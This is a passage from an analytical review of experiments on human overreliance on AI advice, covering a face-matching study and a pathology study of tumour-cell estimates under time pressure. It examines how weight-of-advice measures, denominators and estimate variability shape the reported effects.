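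The reported rate of overreliance also depends heavily on the denominator. Participants gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 138 times. This is 1.4% of all 10,062 decisions, 18% of the 774 decisions where the aid was wrong, and about 40% of the decisions where the aid was wrong and the person was initially right. The lowest figure measures how much harm the aid did overall, and the highest measures how well people resisted its mistakes.

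### An easier test

Before this experiment, Hua and colleagues ran another with the same aim, after preregistering their predictions and analysis plan. It used a different set of faces, the short Glasgow Face Matching Test 2. The effects were in the predicted direction but were not statistically significant, despite a large sample. Participants did unexpectedly well without the aid, so the researchers suspected that there was too little room for improvement and switched to faces that were harder to match.

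An experiment in Hua's thesis illustrates the problem. It gave 56 psychology students the same easier test, with the same three viewing times and an equally reliable aid. It may be an early version of the preregistered experiment, so it should not count as additional evidence. The students were right on 84.5% of pairs before seeing the aid's answer and 89.1% afterwards. They changed 8.2% of their answers when the viewing time was 2 seconds, 6.7% when it was 5 and 7.1% when it was 10, and these rates did not differ significantly.

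At that level of accuracy, a student would disagree with the aid on only about 21% of pairs, or five or six in a block of 26. Participants in the later experiment disagreed with it on about ten. The suspected ceiling is therefore a reasonable explanation for the weaker result. Still, only the later experiment produced a significant finding, and its materials were chosen after the first had failed to produce one. A third experiment with the harder faces would be a better test than either.

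In the thesis, shorter viewing times also lowered accuracy on pairs showing two different people, but not on pairs showing the same person. If that pattern holds at a border, less time would mainly let more impostors through. Overall accuracy would understate the effect, since most travellers are who they claim to be.

### Tumour cells estimated alone and with AI

The pathology experiment used a continuous scale to measure dependence on AI, which can detect small shifts that a yes-or-no answer would miss. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Twenty-five were pathologists, and more than half of the group had over 15 years of experience. They first judged every image without AI, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI system's prediction on the screen. Half of the images in each session came with a 10-second countdown.

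Some genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour cells in the sample. If a pathologist overestimates that share, a laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation. Pathologists usually estimate the share by eye, and they often disagree with one another.

The researchers had trained the AI, a cell detector, on one set of breast cancer images. The experiment added images from two other sets, one of which showed colorectal cancer. The AI's predictions were very accurate for about half of the images and off by varying amounts for the rest. The display also marked the cells the AI had detected and showed typical examples of those it had classified as tumour and non-tumour.

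Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) describe the timer in more detail in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. They had estimated that entering an answer takes at least 7 seconds, but pilot participants found 7 seconds too short, so the team allowed 10. The image and the AI's prediction blurred after three quarters of the time had passed, but experts could still submit an estimate after the countdown ended. As in the face experiment, the limit mainly restricted how long participants could look, not how long they could take to answer. Unlike in the face experiment, the pathologists could see the advice while they looked.

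This earlier paper uses the same 28 experts, 20 images and 560 AI-aided estimates, as does a short paper by Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. The three papers describe one experiment, so their agreement that reliance rose under time pressure is not a replication.

### Weight of advice

With *I* for a person's initial estimate, *A* for the advice and *F* for the final estimate, the weight of advice introduced earlier is

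weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

People can move past the advice, which gives a value above 1, or away from it, which gives a negative value. Rosbach and colleagues used a normalised form that always lies between 0 and 1:

normalised weight = |*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|)

The vertical bars mean that the direction of a difference is ignored. The two measures agree as long as the final estimate lies between the initial estimate and the advice. The measures give the following values for an initial estimate of 40% and advice of 60%.

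| Final estimate | Weight of advice | Normalised weight |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 30% | −0.5 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the person has moved away from the advice, yet the normalised weight counts this as some reliance on it.

Rosbach and colleagues found an average normalised weight of 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). The two papers from 2024 give 0.49 and 0.55. The 2026 paper excluded cases with three identical estimates, for which the formula would divide zero by zero, and this probably explains the difference.

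These averages look high. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports that studies of advice typically find a mean weight of about 0.3. Clinicians seem to give algorithms more weight than that. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, the mean was 0.44 for advice from an algorithm and 0.31 for advice from another clinician. But the pathologists' 0.5 is not directly comparable with these figures, because it is a normalised weight, which is higher than the ordinary weight used in those studies whenever people move away from the advice.

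An average weight near 0.5 can also come from very different habits. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, general practitioners gave the advice a mean weight of 0.54 but ignored it completely in 29% of their responses. A rise from 0.48 to 0.54 could mean that pathologists moved slightly closer to the AI's answer on every image, or that they copied its answer on a few more images.

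### Estimates that change without advice

The pathologists' estimates would have changed somewhat between the two sessions even without advice. The normalised weight includes movement in any direction, so this random variation is counted as reliance. For example, an expert who ignores the AI might first estimate 40%, see the AI predict 60%, and then be equally likely to estimate 35% or 45%. The normalised weight would be 0.17 for 35% and 0.25 for 45%, an average of 0.21.

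If haste makes the same expert less consistent, so that the second estimate is 30% or 50%, the average rises to 0.38. Reliance then appears to have nearly doubled, even though the expert still ignores the AI. Time pressure did make the pathologists less accurate. Their unaided estimates were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. If their estimates also became more variable, that variability could explain some or all of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54.

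Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts the final estimate from the initial one and the AI's prediction. The AI's prediction had a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the weight of the initial estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This method accounts for the direction of a change, but it has a related weakness. The AI's predictions and the pathologists' opinions are both related to the truth, so the AI's prediction would help to predict a pathologist's second estimate even if the pathologist never saw it, especially when the first estimate is erratic.

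An invented example shows roughly how large this effect could be. Suppose an expert's settled opinions about the images have a standard deviation of 25 points, single estimates differ from those opinions by 10 points, and the AI's predictions differ from them by 20. The regression would then give the AI a weight of 0.18 even though the expert had seen none of its predictions. If haste raised the expert's variability from 10 to 13 points, the weight would rise by 0.07 to 0.25, an increase as large as the one in the experiment.

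The AI clearly influenced the pathologists. Their average error was significantly smaller with the AI, at 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 points with the countdown. Hurried experts with the AI did slightly better than unhurried experts without it. The regression weights were also well above those in the invented example. Whether the AI's influence increased under time pressure remains uncertain. A control group that estimated the images twice without AI, under both time conditions, would show how much of the measured increase to expect from inconsistency alone.

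The same problem affects a more encouraging result. The AI's prediction had a weight of 0.74 in the regression when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Experts may have recognised poor advice, but sorting the cases this way also puts first estimates that happened to be far off into the good-advice group. In those cases, a second attempt would tend to be nearer the truth, and therefore nearer the AI's prediction, even without advice.

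Rosbach and colleagues grouped experts into four levels of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, and the normalised weight fell by 0.06 with each step up. If the countdown did increase reliance on the AI, the increase was about as large as the difference between one level and the next.

### A weaker tie to the first estimate

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* found that the pathologists followed wrong predictions more readily when those predictions resembled their own earlier mistakes. In such cases, the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.60 and the pathologist's first estimate had a weight of 0.25. When the AI's prediction was further from the first estimate, the weights were 0.43 for the prediction and 0.47 for the first estimate.

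Rosbach and colleagues conclude in this paper that time pressure weakened this confirmation bias. However, their analysis of time used a different measure, namely how strongly the distance between the final estimate and the AI's prediction depended on the distance between the first estimate and the AI's prediction. If someone always gives the AI a weight *w*, then

final estimate − AI's prediction = (1 − *w*) × (first estimate − AI's prediction)

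A slope of 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it therefore means the weight on the advice rose from 0.35 to 0.44, whether or not the experts favoured predictions they already agreed with. The apparent drop in confirmation bias needs no separate explanation, because it may be the same increase in reliance measured another way.

### How often and how far

Rosbach and colleagues turned the percentages into a yes-or-no judgement to count harmful reliance. Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so they treated an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value. They then looked for cases in which an expert's unaided estimate was correct but the expert moved to the wrong side after a wrong prediction.

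| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct estimates overturned | 19 of 280 (7%) | 19 of 280 (7%) |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The number of overturned estimates was the same with and without time pressure, but the errors were larger on average under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure did not make this kind of error more frequent but appeared to make it more severe.

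A count of overturned estimates can miss an increase in dependence on the AI that the size of the errors would reveal. Suppose a sample contains 20% tumour cells, an expert first estimates 22%, and the AI predicts 40%. An expert who gives the AI a weight of one third ends up at 28%, and one who gives it a weight of 0.9 ends up at about 38%. Both final estimates cross the 25% threshold, so each counts as one overturned estimate, but the first is off by 8 points and the second by 18. In a sample with 50% tumour cells, an AI prediction of 80% could move an expert from 45% to 70% without changing the count, because both estimates are above 25%.

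In this experiment, however, the evidence that the errors became larger is weak. Each condition had only 19 cases, and the errors varied widely, with standard deviations of 17 and 21 points. If the cases are treated as independent, the difference of 8.4 points has a standard error of about 6, so chance could easily have produced it. In the short 2024 paper, Rosbach and colleagues also reported higher reliance in these cases with the countdown, at 0.65 compared with 0.58, but that difference is smaller than its standard error. They presented both comparisons as descriptive and did not test them.

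The finding that the frequency stayed the same is just as uncertain, because with 280 estimates in each condition, the experiment could have missed a rise from 7% to 11%. Some of the 38 overturned estimates would also have crossed the 25% line without any advice, particularly those that started close to it.

The 7% is a share of all 560 AI-aided estimates, including those for which the AI was right and those for which the expert had been wrong from the start, so it does not mean that pathologists resisted 93% of the wrong advice. Calculated the same way, the figure for the face experiment is 1.4%, although people there gave in to about 40% of the wrong advice that contradicted a correct answer. Rosbach and colleagues do not report how often the AI contradicted a correct first estimate, so their experts could have been much more or much less resistant than the face matchers.

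The AI also led experts to correct 29 estimates that had been on the wrong side of the line. Harmful changes of side therefore slightly outnumbered helpful ones, 38 to 29, even though the AI reduced the average error. The difference could be due to chance, but it illustrates that an aid can bring estimates closer to the truth without improving the decisions based on them.

Whether the frequency or size of errors matters more depends on how the estimate is used. If a laboratory only needs to know whether a sample is suitable for sequencing, estimates of 28% and 38% have the same consequence. If a doctor uses the percentage itself, for example to judge how much cancer remains after treatment, the larger error is worse.
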